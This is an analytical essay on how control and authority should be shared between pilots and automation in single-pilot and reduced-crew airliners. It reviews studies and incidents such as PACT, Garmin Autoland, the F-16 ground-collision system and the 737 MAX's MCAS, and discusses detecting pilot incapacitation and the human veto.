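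In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*, Tokadlı and Dorneich draw on tests in which twenty pilots evaluated a playbook for single-pilot airliners, where software replaces the second pilot. The pilots wanted the software to look more human and said this would make them more willing to accept it. It would also lead them to expect more of it, and Tokadlı and Dorneich warn that people trust a system less and use it less often when it doesn't meet the expectations its appearance created. That seems a good reason not to make the software look more human.

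A team working with NASA tested plays with 12 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios of 12 to 15 minutes. About four minutes into each, something went wrong, and an alert appeared on a tablet mounted on the cockpit wall. The pilot called the matching play by touch or voice, and the software recommended four diversions. In half the scenarios, the tablet also showed the reasons for each recommendation and an electronic checklist divided between pilot and software, and let the pilot use sliders to change the importance of each factor. In the other half, the pilots had only the recommendations and a paper checklist.

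The extra tools made no measurable difference to workload, situation awareness or the time pilots took to deal with the event. Seven of the 12 pilots used the sliders in at most one scenario. In the most serious events, only four pilots with the full set of tools accepted the top recommendation, and another four rejected every recommendation. Pilots who spent more of their time on the full version of the tablet reported a lower workload, but this may be because less busy pilots had more time to look at it.

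The pilots called a play in both halves of the trial, so the results cannot show whether plays are better than software that starts by itself. They suggest that many pilots will ignore a chance to adjust the automation, at least with as little training as these pilots had.

### The pilot pays first

Letting pilots decide when tasks change hands keeps them in charge of who does what, prevents unexpected handovers, and removes the need for sensors to estimate workload. But delegating is itself a task, so it adds to a pilot's workload before the automation can reduce it.

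Suppose a pilot needs four minutes to compare airports by hand, but only 20 seconds to call a play and another minute to check the software's answer (these timings are invented). Delegating then saves two minutes and 40 seconds. But the pilot has to spend the 20 seconds first, and in the opening minute of an engine fire, that leaves less time for flying the aircraft or running the fire checklist.

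A pilot can delegate tasks to the automation early, while there is still time to spare, but this requires predicting the workload, as does deciding when to wake a resting colleague. Pilots may hesitate less to delegate to automation, since doing so doesn't disturb anyone's rest. But a pilot absorbed in one problem may not notice that other tasks are being neglected, and so not ask for help.

### Comparing the two directly

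*Teaming With Technology*, a review by Johnson (2025), cites experiments in which Sauer and colleagues tested both approaches. This is a different Johnson from the one who simulated arrivals at Los Angeles. Thirty-six people trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated process-control task, not a flying task, then worked at it for four hours, partly in quiet and partly under noise meant to cause stress. For one group, the software changed the level of automation when certain events occurred, and for another, in response to the person's performance. Members of the third group changed the level themselves.

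No group clearly performed better than the others. Those who made their own changes managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The group whose automation reacted to performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two. Johnson suggests that people may worry about the automation taking over whenever their performance slips.

If performance is about equal, letting the pilot decide has the advantage, because a system that waits for the pilot's request is easier to build than one that has to assess how the pilot is doing. But with 36 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance. Noise is also a steady stress, unlike an alarm, a radio call and an airport closure all arriving at once, which is when asking for help should be hardest.

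A related experiment gives some reason to think that people under stress can still ask automation for help. All 60 participants controlled the level of automation, but some chose freely, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose high levels of automation. However, the participants had trained for four hours and, again, were not flying an aircraft.

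Johnson pools the results of 35 studies and recommends automation that can start changes itself but that a person can quickly override. The analysis provides little support for this advice, though it may be good. It mainly compares automation that changes with automation that stays fixed, and Johnson counts changes as adaptive whether the person or the machine starts them. Johnson also attributes Sauer and colleagues' finding of no clear benefit to a low-stress setting, although they tested people in noise as well as in quiet.

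### Agreeing the machine's authority before take-off

British defence researchers designed a scheme in which the pilot makes this decision before the mission, with attention to spare. The scheme, PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), came out of a Ministry of Defence project to help fast-jet pilots. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes it as a set of contracts. The pilot decides how much authority the computer has over each task and agrees the conditions under which that authority may grow or shrink.

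| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Does the whole task |
| 1 | At call | Advise when asked | Asks for advice if needed, then acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without being asked | Decides whether to take the advice, then acts |
| 3 | In support | Advise, and act once authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Announce an action and carry it out | Can call it off |
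| 5 | Automatic | Act by itself | Can interrupt |

The middle four names are army terms for kinds of support, so military users would already know roughly what they mean. The pilot can also change a level in flight by voice, on a touch screen, or with buttons on the stick and throttle.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional mission in which the lone pilot of a strike aircraft is flying home from an attack. A missile radar picks up the aircraft. The release of chaff, which confuses radar, is at level 5, so the computer would normally release it without asking. But the pilot has agreed that this level may drop to 4, 2 or 0 in some situations, for example when less than 30 percent of the chaff is left. Stocks are low, so the level drops to 4. The computer announces that it is about to release chaff, which gives the pilot a chance to save what is left.

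A missile then explodes close by, and the aircraft starts leaking fuel. Re-routing is at level 2. The computer finds two routes to another airfield and recommends one, but leaves the choice to the pilot. He asks for details of both and takes the recommended one. Then he does nothing. He keeps looking down at the map, ignores the advice to drop his external tanks and does not start the climb, and the aircraft begins to lose height. The computer concludes from his gaze, his signs of stress and the unfinished tasks that he is no longer coping. Under the rules he agreed on the ground, it makes these changes:

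- **Flight control goes from 1 to 2.** The computer tells him, unasked, to check his altitude.
- **Avoiding the ground goes from 2 to 3.** The computer may now act if he authorises it.
- **Electronic countermeasures and flares go from 3 to 4.** The computer will use them unless he objects.
- **Manoeuvring to avoid missiles goes from 3 to 2.** The computer may only advise, because fuel is short.

The last change reduces the machine's authority at a moment when the pilot is overloaded. A system based on a single workload score would have given the machine more authority over every task, including violent turns that the aircraft may no longer have the fuel for. Agreeing on levels task by task allows for such exceptions, provided someone thinks of them beforehand. The pilot can also ask why a level changed and overrule the change.

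An RAF test pilot flew the original version of this mission repeatedly for a demonstration in 2001. Taylor and colleagues later added the pilot's disorientation as a paper exercise. The demonstration showed that the scheme could work, but not that it works better than other schemes, because it used only one expert pilot and compared the scheme with no others.

PACT combines the two approaches fairly well. The machine starts changes without waiting for an overloaded pilot to act, but only within limits the pilot has set. Its weakness is that the pilot has to remember those settings. Ten tasks, each with a normal level and two alternatives, would have 30 settings, and pilots who forget one will be as surprised by it as if they had never chosen it. The computer's estimate of how well the pilot is coping can also be wrong, as in any adaptive system.

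An airline would probably write the rules itself, since it could hardly let every captain fly with different ones. All its pilots could then train on the same rules, which would make the automation more predictable. But the airline would be agreeing to the contract more than the pilot would, and much of PACT's appeal is that pilots agree to the contracts that bind them.

### A partner that asks first

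In the European "Third Pilot" concept, the software suggests a change during the flight and the crew approve it. *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (Cahill, Callari and colleagues, 2018) presents this as a partnership in which the crew and the software are in charge together. The partnership is not fully equal, because the crew can turn down the software's proposals and are accountable for the outcome, except in a few critical situations, such as pilot incapacitation, when the software may take charge.

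The software monitors the flight and the crew. One part of its display shows the risks to the flight and the options, such as other airports with their weather and the fuel remaining. Another part lists the crew's tasks and the automation's tasks. Most functions can be shared as well as handed over. For example, the software might assess a risk, and the crew might accept or reject its assessment.

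The software tracks the pilots' eyes, gestures, head movements and use of the controls to determine when to offer help. These signals are hard to interpret without background knowledge. Frequent blinking, for example, may matter much more on the last day of a pilot's roster than on the first. Cahill and colleagues therefore suggest that pilots might tell the system how they are, much as they would tell a colleague before a flight. But they note that pilots would need to be able to do this without incriminating themselves if someone later checked the records. Pilots are unlikely to admit to a recording device that they slept badly, even if they would tell a colleague.

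The project behind the concept ran from 2013 to 2016 with European Union funding. Eight people took part in the first round of simulator trials and 12 in the second, in crews of two. The researchers collected their opinions in interviews, questionnaires and workshops, and held more than 20 other sessions with pilots and aviation specialists. The responses were favourable. All 19 people asked about Air France flight 447 thought the Third Pilot would have played a significant part in preventing the accident, but that is easier to conclude once the cause is known. During the flight, the software might have had the same false speed readings as the crew.

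Cahill and colleagues also report that the concept might reduce the probability of a fatal accident by 43 percent. Nobody measured this. Pilots and other experts judged how the concept would affect events in a model of aviation risk, and the researchers worked out the total from their answers. The figure describes the finished concept, not the prototype that the crews tried. (The project had set out to cut the accident rate by 80 percent.)

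The trials provide little evidence about pilots flying alone, and Cahill and colleagues mention single-pilot flying only as a possible extension. Answering yes or no to the software's proposal takes much less attention than realising that help is needed and choosing which task to hand over, so in a sudden emergency this approach should suit a lone pilot better than a playbook would. But the pilot still has to answer at the busiest moment and, with no time to consider the proposal, may approve whatever it is.

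### When the AI offers to fly

A military experiment has since compared two ways of getting help, asking for it and accepting an offer of it. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, online April 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a test set-up for studying how airmen and AI can share tasks. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter. They had to hit several ground targets, refuel in the air, and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace, while using information from a drone.

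They flew the mission in three ways. In one, they had no help. In another, they could switch on a simple autopilot that held altitude and heading. In the third, an AI offered to take over the flying, and they accepted or refused.

| Average result | No help | Pilot switches on the autopilot | AI offers, pilot accepts or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
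| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The results improve from left to right, and Paul and colleagues credit the system's growing autonomy. But practice could explain much of the improvement. Participants used the three versions in the order shown and then repeated them, and the mission changed only in details such as coordinates and call signs. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the autopilot could not, and this would have helped even if the pilot had switched it on.

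Paul and colleagues do not give the number of participants or their flying experience, and they report no significance tests. If each version involved the same number of strikes, the smallest number per version that fits all three percentages is 24, with eight, three and two misses. The AI's offers would then have done better than the pilot-operated autopilot by one strike. The set-up could be useful for a larger study, but these figures do not show who should start the change.

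### Four pilots and a countdown

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, published online in April 2026) reports a test of an assistant that started a task by itself. The study used an Airbus A330 model in a simulator at Cranfield University. In the scenario, one pilot was incapacitated and the oil in the left engine overheated during cruise. The assistant then worked through the engine shutdown checklist for the remaining pilot. It showed a countdown of five to ten seconds before each action, and in some runs it also spoke or moved the throttle lever. It left some critical steps, such as turning off the engine's fuel, to the pilot.

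Four pilots tried it: two military pilots, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. (The paper calls all four professional.) They liked the idea of handing over checklist work, but they felt rushed. They did not see overheating oil at cruising altitude as urgent, and first wanted to set the other engine to the right power, arrange a descent with air traffic control and find out what was wrong. One said he might have decided to leave the engine running.

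Instead, the pilots watched the assistant. One worried that it would move the switch for the wrong engine. Another complained about having to take over a half-finished checklist without knowing which steps had been done. Pilots could stop an action only by switching off the whole system, so stopping one step meant losing help with all the others. Longer countdowns might not have solved the problem because, as one pilot pointed out, people tend to watch a timer and neglect almost everything else.

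During the design work, the pilots themselves had estimated how long each step should take, but in the simulator they found those timings too fast. This is awkward for any scheme that relies on agreement beforehand, including PACT, because even experienced people who have thought about the exact checklist can misjudge on the ground what they will want in the air. A pilot would need to rehearse such an agreement in a simulator before relying on it in flight.

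The study is too small to show how common these reactions would be. Saunders and colleagues used only a simple prototype and reported only interviews, so they cannot say whether the assistant reduced workload or errors. They also did not compare it with a version that the pilot starts.

The pilots themselves suggested a button to activate the assistant, so that they could deal with the descent and the radio first and hand over the checklist when they were ready. Delegating with one press takes about as little attention as possible. But in half the scenarios the engine overheated while the pilot was out of the seat, so nobody would have been there to press the button.

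## When may the machine overrule or replace the pilot?

A pilot who is out of the seat, unconscious or seconds from hitting a mountain cannot ask for help. Engineers have built systems for these cases that act without being asked, and sometimes against what the pilot is doing. These systems have four kinds of authority.

| Power | Example | Trigger | How the pilot cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting unless the pilot objects | Automatic collision avoidance in airliners | Another aircraft on a collision course | Disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand |
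| Acting when the pilot does not respond | Emergency autoland in small aircraft | A button, lost cabin pressure, erratic flying or long inactivity | Presses the autopilot key or disconnect button once |
| Limiting the pilot's input | Flight-envelope protection | Speed, bank or wing angle near a set limit | Cannot on an Airbus in normal operation; can switch it off in some light aircraft |
| Acting against the pilot's input | Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16 | A flight path about to meet the ground | Uses an override |

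### Acting unless the pilot objects

Airliners carry equipment that tracks the transponder signals of nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. On some newer ones the autopilot flies it, and a pilot who disagrees can disconnect the autopilot.

The case for the automatic version is strong, because the manoeuvre works reliably only if both aircraft carry out their part of it. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the equipment on a Russian airliner issued an instruction to climb while a controller told the crew to descend. The crew followed the controller, but an approaching cargo jet was also descending, as its own equipment had instructed. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

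Rutten and colleagues assume that any aircraft approved for eMCO would have the automatic version, so that a lone pilot would only have to monitor it. They warn that an unexpected manoeuvre may still surprise the pilot and interrupt another task, with no colleague to help. In their report on single-pilot operations, they list automatic collision avoidance among the functions already in use, but they give no figures on how often it has worked or failed.

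### Acting when the pilot does not respond

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that anyone on board can start with a button. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio announcements, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Emergency Autoland can also start by itself. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system first steadies the aircraft if it detects erratic flying, or descends if the cabin loses pressure. In both cases it then checks for pilot input and takes over only if there is none. A notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority lists a third automatic trigger, long inactivity. According to King Air Magazine, a message appears after 20 minutes in which nobody has touched a Garmin control. A minute later the message turns amber and a chime sounds. After another 30 seconds it turns red and the landing sequence begins.

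A pilot can cancel Autoland with a single press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. A message then explains how to restart it, in case a passenger pressed the button by mistake. A single-press cancel would need more thought in an airliner. Rutten and colleagues want to keep an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls, and a pilot who slumps forward could press a disconnect button. Requiring a second, deliberate press might prevent this while still letting a conscious pilot cancel quickly.

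Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation of Autoland in a real emergency since its certification in May 2020. It happened on 20 December 2025, and neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes how a twin-engine aircraft with no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and began broadcasting "pilot incapacitation". The controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away, and it landed safely.

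The operating company later said the pilots chose to leave the system on. They were in cloud and ice above mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned. The company also described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots could leave it on, in which case it would fly the aircraft, choose the airport and report that they were incapacitated, or they could switch it off and do everything themselves. They could not correct the incapacitation message while Autoland kept flying.

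The official record adds little. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the emergency system activated. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the NTSB, the US accident investigator, said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate.

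Autoland has made one real emergency landing, in difficult conditions, which is good evidence that it can fly the aircraft down, but it has not yet rescued an incapacitated pilot. The landing also showed that a conscious pilot who chooses not to intervene can be indistinguishable from one who has collapsed, both to the software and to everyone listening.

### Limiting what the pilot can do

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe ranges of speed, bank and angle to the airflow. Airbus's hard limits are the strictest form.

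AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a gentler Garmin system for light aircraft that nudges the controls when the aircraft gets too fast, too slow or too steeply banked. If the pilot keeps fighting the nudges, as someone disoriented in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot doesn't turn the autopilot off after a while, Autoland starts. The pilot can refuse at each stage, and the system takes more control only as evidence builds that something is wrong.

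The service record of envelope protection is hard to assess because the stalls it prevents don't appear in accident reports, but its failures are easier to find. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The protection pushed the nose down although nothing was wrong with the aircraft's flight path, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots could stop the descent. They later switched off part of the air-data system, which put the flight controls into a back-up mode without the protection.

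When the speed readings failed on Air France Flight 447, the flight controls dropped the stall protection just before the pilots needed it. Hard limits depend on accurate measurements, so when the data is doubtful, a designer has to choose between keeping the limits and removing them without much warning.

Rutten and colleagues still see a use for envelope protection in single-pilot airliners during take-off and landing. If the pilot collapses during either phase, a limit that is already active can prevent a dangerous turn or dive before any system detects the collapse.

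### Acting against the pilot

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system can take control from the pilot. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. At the last moment when the jet can still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot. A healthy pilot would normally have pulled up earlier, so the system seldom interrupts deliberate low flying.

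Automatic ground collision avoidance guards mostly against failures of the pilot rather than the aircraft. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's head and cause unconsciousness. A pilot can also become disoriented, or focus so closely on a target that they don't notice the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, writes that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

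The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is dated, so the manufacturer's may include a later save. Popular Science describes two of the cases, in which pilots lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and the software took over in time to prevent a crash. Because the pilots were unconscious and their jets were diving, both would almost certainly have crashed without it.

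The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths of this kind. The count of saves cannot confirm that figure without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent. The published totals also leave out needless activations. Even so, this is by far the best service record of any machine that overrules a pilot.

The system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, but Defence Blog notes that it has a pilot override. Even the system with the most aggressive power of the four therefore leaves the pilot a veto, though very little time to use it.

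### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX also moved the aircraft's nose against the pilots' wishes. Boeing added the software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), to make the new model handle like older 737s at steep angles to the airflow. When the angle became too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

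On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor, which led MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they released them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the tail, but Boeing had disabled this cutoff for MCAS. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

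Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The crew cut the power to the tail's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the back-up hand wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. So telling pilots about a system is not enough if they can't cancel it in the conditions it creates.

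Both aircraft had two pilots. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit. The crew cut power to the tail's trim motor and reached Jakarta. One flight proves little about crew size, but a lone pilot would have had to hold the nose up, work the switches, silence false warnings and find the right checklist.

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) attributes the MCAS failures to a fixed assignment of authority combined with faulty sensor data. After the accidents, Boeing changed the software so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

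Those changes suggest several requirements for any safe override. It should act only on evidence from more than one source, and the A321 incident shows that the sources must be unlikely to fail together. A mistaken action should be small or brief enough for the pilot to correct. Pilots should know that the system exists, practise with it and be able to see when it is acting. They must be able to cancel it under the forces and workload of the emergency, and it should then stay off. The F-16 system acts especially briefly, pulling up and returning control within seconds, whereas MCAS kept reactivating for minutes.

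### One real alarm in a hundred

A machine that replaces an incapacitated pilot first has to detect the incapacitation. The false alarms that would needlessly wake a resting colleague become more serious if each one hands control to a machine. The calculation below rests on three assumptions:

- A pilot suddenly collapses once per million flight hours.
- The detector notices 99 percent of collapses.
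- It gives one false alarm per 10,000 flight hours.

In a million hours, the detector would give 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 1 percent of its alarms (0.99 ÷ 100.99) would be real. The table shows what happens when the designer improves one part of the system at a time.

| Per million flight hours | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions above | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
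| Detector notices every collapse | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| One false alarm per 100,000 hours | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| One false alarm per million hours | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false alarm rate and hardly at all on how well the system detects real collapses. At the lowest medical estimate for older pilots, 0.06 collapses per million hours, about one alarm in 1,700 would be real.

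If the automation took over at every alarm, it would take control from 50 healthy pilots a year at an airline with 500,000 hours of solo cruise. Some would cancel the takeover at once, but others might be in the middle of a checklist or a turn around a storm.

### Ask first, if there is time

A cheap remedy is to challenge the pilot before taking over, as Autoland does. This requires a button and a voice prompt but no new sensor. Suppose that a healthy pilot answers 99 challenges out of 100 and an unconscious one never answers. The 100 false alarms then lead to one false takeover, and the share of takeovers that are justified rises from 1 to 50 percent. The airline would have one mistaken takeover every two years instead of 50 a year.

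That estimate is probably optimistic, because whatever caused the false alarm may also keep the pilot from answering. For example, a pilot in an oxygen mask who is struggling with a failure may show signs of stress, stop touching the usual controls and miss the prompt. A question that requires some thought would detect more partial incapacitation than a button press, but it would also demand more attention from a busy pilot. Rutten and colleagues want designers to ensure that such a device does not interfere with flying.

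Asking the pilot takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on where the aircraft is. An airliner in cruise covers about eight nautical miles (15 km) a minute. With Autoland's inactivity timing, it would fly on for 21 and a half minutes, or about 170 nautical miles, after the pilot's last action. The passengers would probably be safe if the autopilot was working. But a pilot whose heart had stopped would almost certainly be dead by then, whereas a colleague in the next seat could have called for help within a minute or two.

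Near the ground, the automation has hardly any time to ask whether the pilot is all right before it takes over. An airliner on final approach descends at about 700 feet a minute, so it would lose 1,050 feet in the 90 seconds that a colleague typically needs to notice a subtle incapacitation. At 200 feet, it is 17 seconds from the runway. Rutten and colleagues therefore require almost instant detection during take-off and landing, envelope protection, or both. But instant detection leaves no time to challenge the pilot first, so the false alarms would return where a mistaken takeover is most dangerous. eMCO avoids this problem because both pilots are in their seats during take-off and landing.

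After a loss of cabin pressure, the aircraft should instead descend at once and prompt the pilot afterwards, because the pilot may have only seconds of clear thinking. The FAA describes Autoland's sequence this way. The pilot can stop a needless descent, though it is inconvenient and could bring the aircraft close to other traffic. Landing needlessly at an airport the machine has chosen is much harder to undo. A sensible design would therefore take the mildest protective action immediately and prompt the pilot again before each more serious one.

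### Steering at the same time

Autoland and the F-16 system switch control from the pilot to the machine and back. Under blended control, both steer at once, and the aircraft follows a weighted mix of their inputs:

command = (1 − *w*) × pilot's input + *w* × machine's input

The pilot has full control when the weight *w* is zero, and the machine has full control when it is one. Suppose the pilot commands 5 degrees of nose-up control and the machine commands 3 degrees of nose-down. With *w* at 0.25, the aircraft gets 3 degrees nose-up. With *w* at 0.75, it gets 1 degree nose-down, although the pilot is still pulling back.

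Blending avoids abrupt handovers, and researchers have used it to help drivers stay in lane. The software can continuously adjust the weight it gives the person's input, based on the person's state or on whether person and machine agree. But this could confuse a pilot, because the same pull on the stick would have different effects from one minute to the next. A weak response might mean that the machine has most of the control, that a control surface is damaged or that there is ice on the wings.

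Uzun and Yildiz studied a related arrangement in which software adds the machine's command to the pilot's and a filter restricts what the machine may add. The filter keeps the pilot's workload between an upper and a lower limit, because too little work can also reduce the pilot's awareness of the flight. Workload here means only how far and how fast the pilot moves the control, and doesn't include mental effort.

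Their main finding is that such limits can drift. In an earlier version of the method, the software calculated the limits from the aircraft's actual motion, which the machine was already affecting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workload is 50 and the machine may shift it by up to 10 from its present value. A fault pushes it to 58, which the filter permits. The software now measures from 58, so it also permits a push to 66, and then one to 74. Each push is within the limit, but nothing caps the total change, which has already reached 24.

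The remedy is to base the workload limits on something the machine cannot affect. During the flight, the software runs a second simulation with the same pilot and aircraft but no assistance, and sets the limits from that. Another limit keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. In the invented example, the limits would stay at 40 and 60, and the filter would block the push to 66. Uzun and Yildiz prove that, in their model, switching the assistance off always satisfies every limit, so the filter always has a safe choice.

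The method was tested on a simulated F-16 following a changing pitch target, with a mathematical model in place of a human pilot. The table shows how much the tracking error changed compared with the modelled pilot working alone.

| The machine's assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
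| Reversed, so that it opposes the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from faulty assistance. But when the machine was working properly, the filter still altered its command 58 percent of the time and removed more than half of the benefit. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often the machine fails, which the simulation does not cover.

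Real pilots would also be harder to model. The simulated pilot was well trained and never got tired, startled or confused, and the software had the exact target the pilot was trying to follow. More importantly, the method treats the pilot working alone as the safe standard. That is right when a system like MCAS goes wrong, but not when the pilot has passed out, because the filter would still keep the machine's actions close to what the pilot would supposedly have done.

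### Should the pilot always have the last word?

In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper for the standards body ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish control authority from command authority. A machine can have control authority, which is the authority to operate the aircraft. Command authority includes the power to break the rules in an emergency, which American regulations give only to the pilot in command and not to the airline. The pilot may have to explain the decision afterwards. The paper also cites a European opinion that "a human is always in command".

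The best argument for a human veto is that emergencies can make a sensible rule dangerous. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese over New York. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. A rule against descending towards anything except a runway would normally be right, but software that enforced it that day could have killed them. A veto also protects against faults in the machine, and the person who is responsible for the outcome should have some means of affecting it.

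But a veto helps only if the pilot's judgement is better than the machine's at that moment. At Überlingen, the crew followed the controller instead of the machine's correct instruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes in late 2014 after becoming disoriented, as the Air Force was starting to install the ground-collision system. A disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is level when it is turning towards the ground, and so may resist a correct recovery.

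The machine can take over from an unconscious pilot without removing the pilot's veto, because the pilot cannot use it. The difficulty is being sure that the pilot is unconscious, and an easy way to cancel the takeover makes a mistake less serious. Disorientation is a harder case, but the F-16's record suggests that a machine can save many disoriented pilots while still letting them override it, provided that it acts late, briefly and only against a danger it can measure.

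A malicious pilot is the hardest case for automatic override because he would use any cancel button available to him. The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 would have passed every challenge and switched off any automatic recovery he could. Stopping such a person requires a machine that nobody in the cockpit can disable, but then the crew could not stop it if it went wrong as MCAS did.

The machine could prevent a pilot from flying a working aircraft into a mountain without having to determine the pilot's intent. But it would need accurate position data, which false satellite signals could corrupt. It would also have to be extremely reliable. If deliberate crashes happened once in 50 million flights (an invented figure), a system that prevented all of them but caused a similar crash once in 40 million flights would kill more people than it saved.

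*The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, a general paper on AI by Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), argues that a machine should become autonomous only after it has mastered the task, meaning that it is indisputably better than human experts. The F-16 system comes close to this standard for one narrow task in one type of aircraft. Autoland has had only one real activation, which is too few to establish mastery. Chignell and colleagues also warn that experts may recognise a machine's mastery too late, a risk that pilots who insist on a veto in every case should consider.

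One compromise would require two people to cancel a few protections, such as the one against hitting terrain. Under eMCO, the resting pilot could be the second person, but might be too sleepy to confirm a genuine fault in time. On a single-pilot flight, the second person would have to be on the ground. Designers would have to decide in advance whether the pilot could cancel the protections alone if the data link failed. Allowing this would give a malicious pilot a reason to cut the link, but forbidding it would leave an honest pilot unable to cancel a faulty protection.
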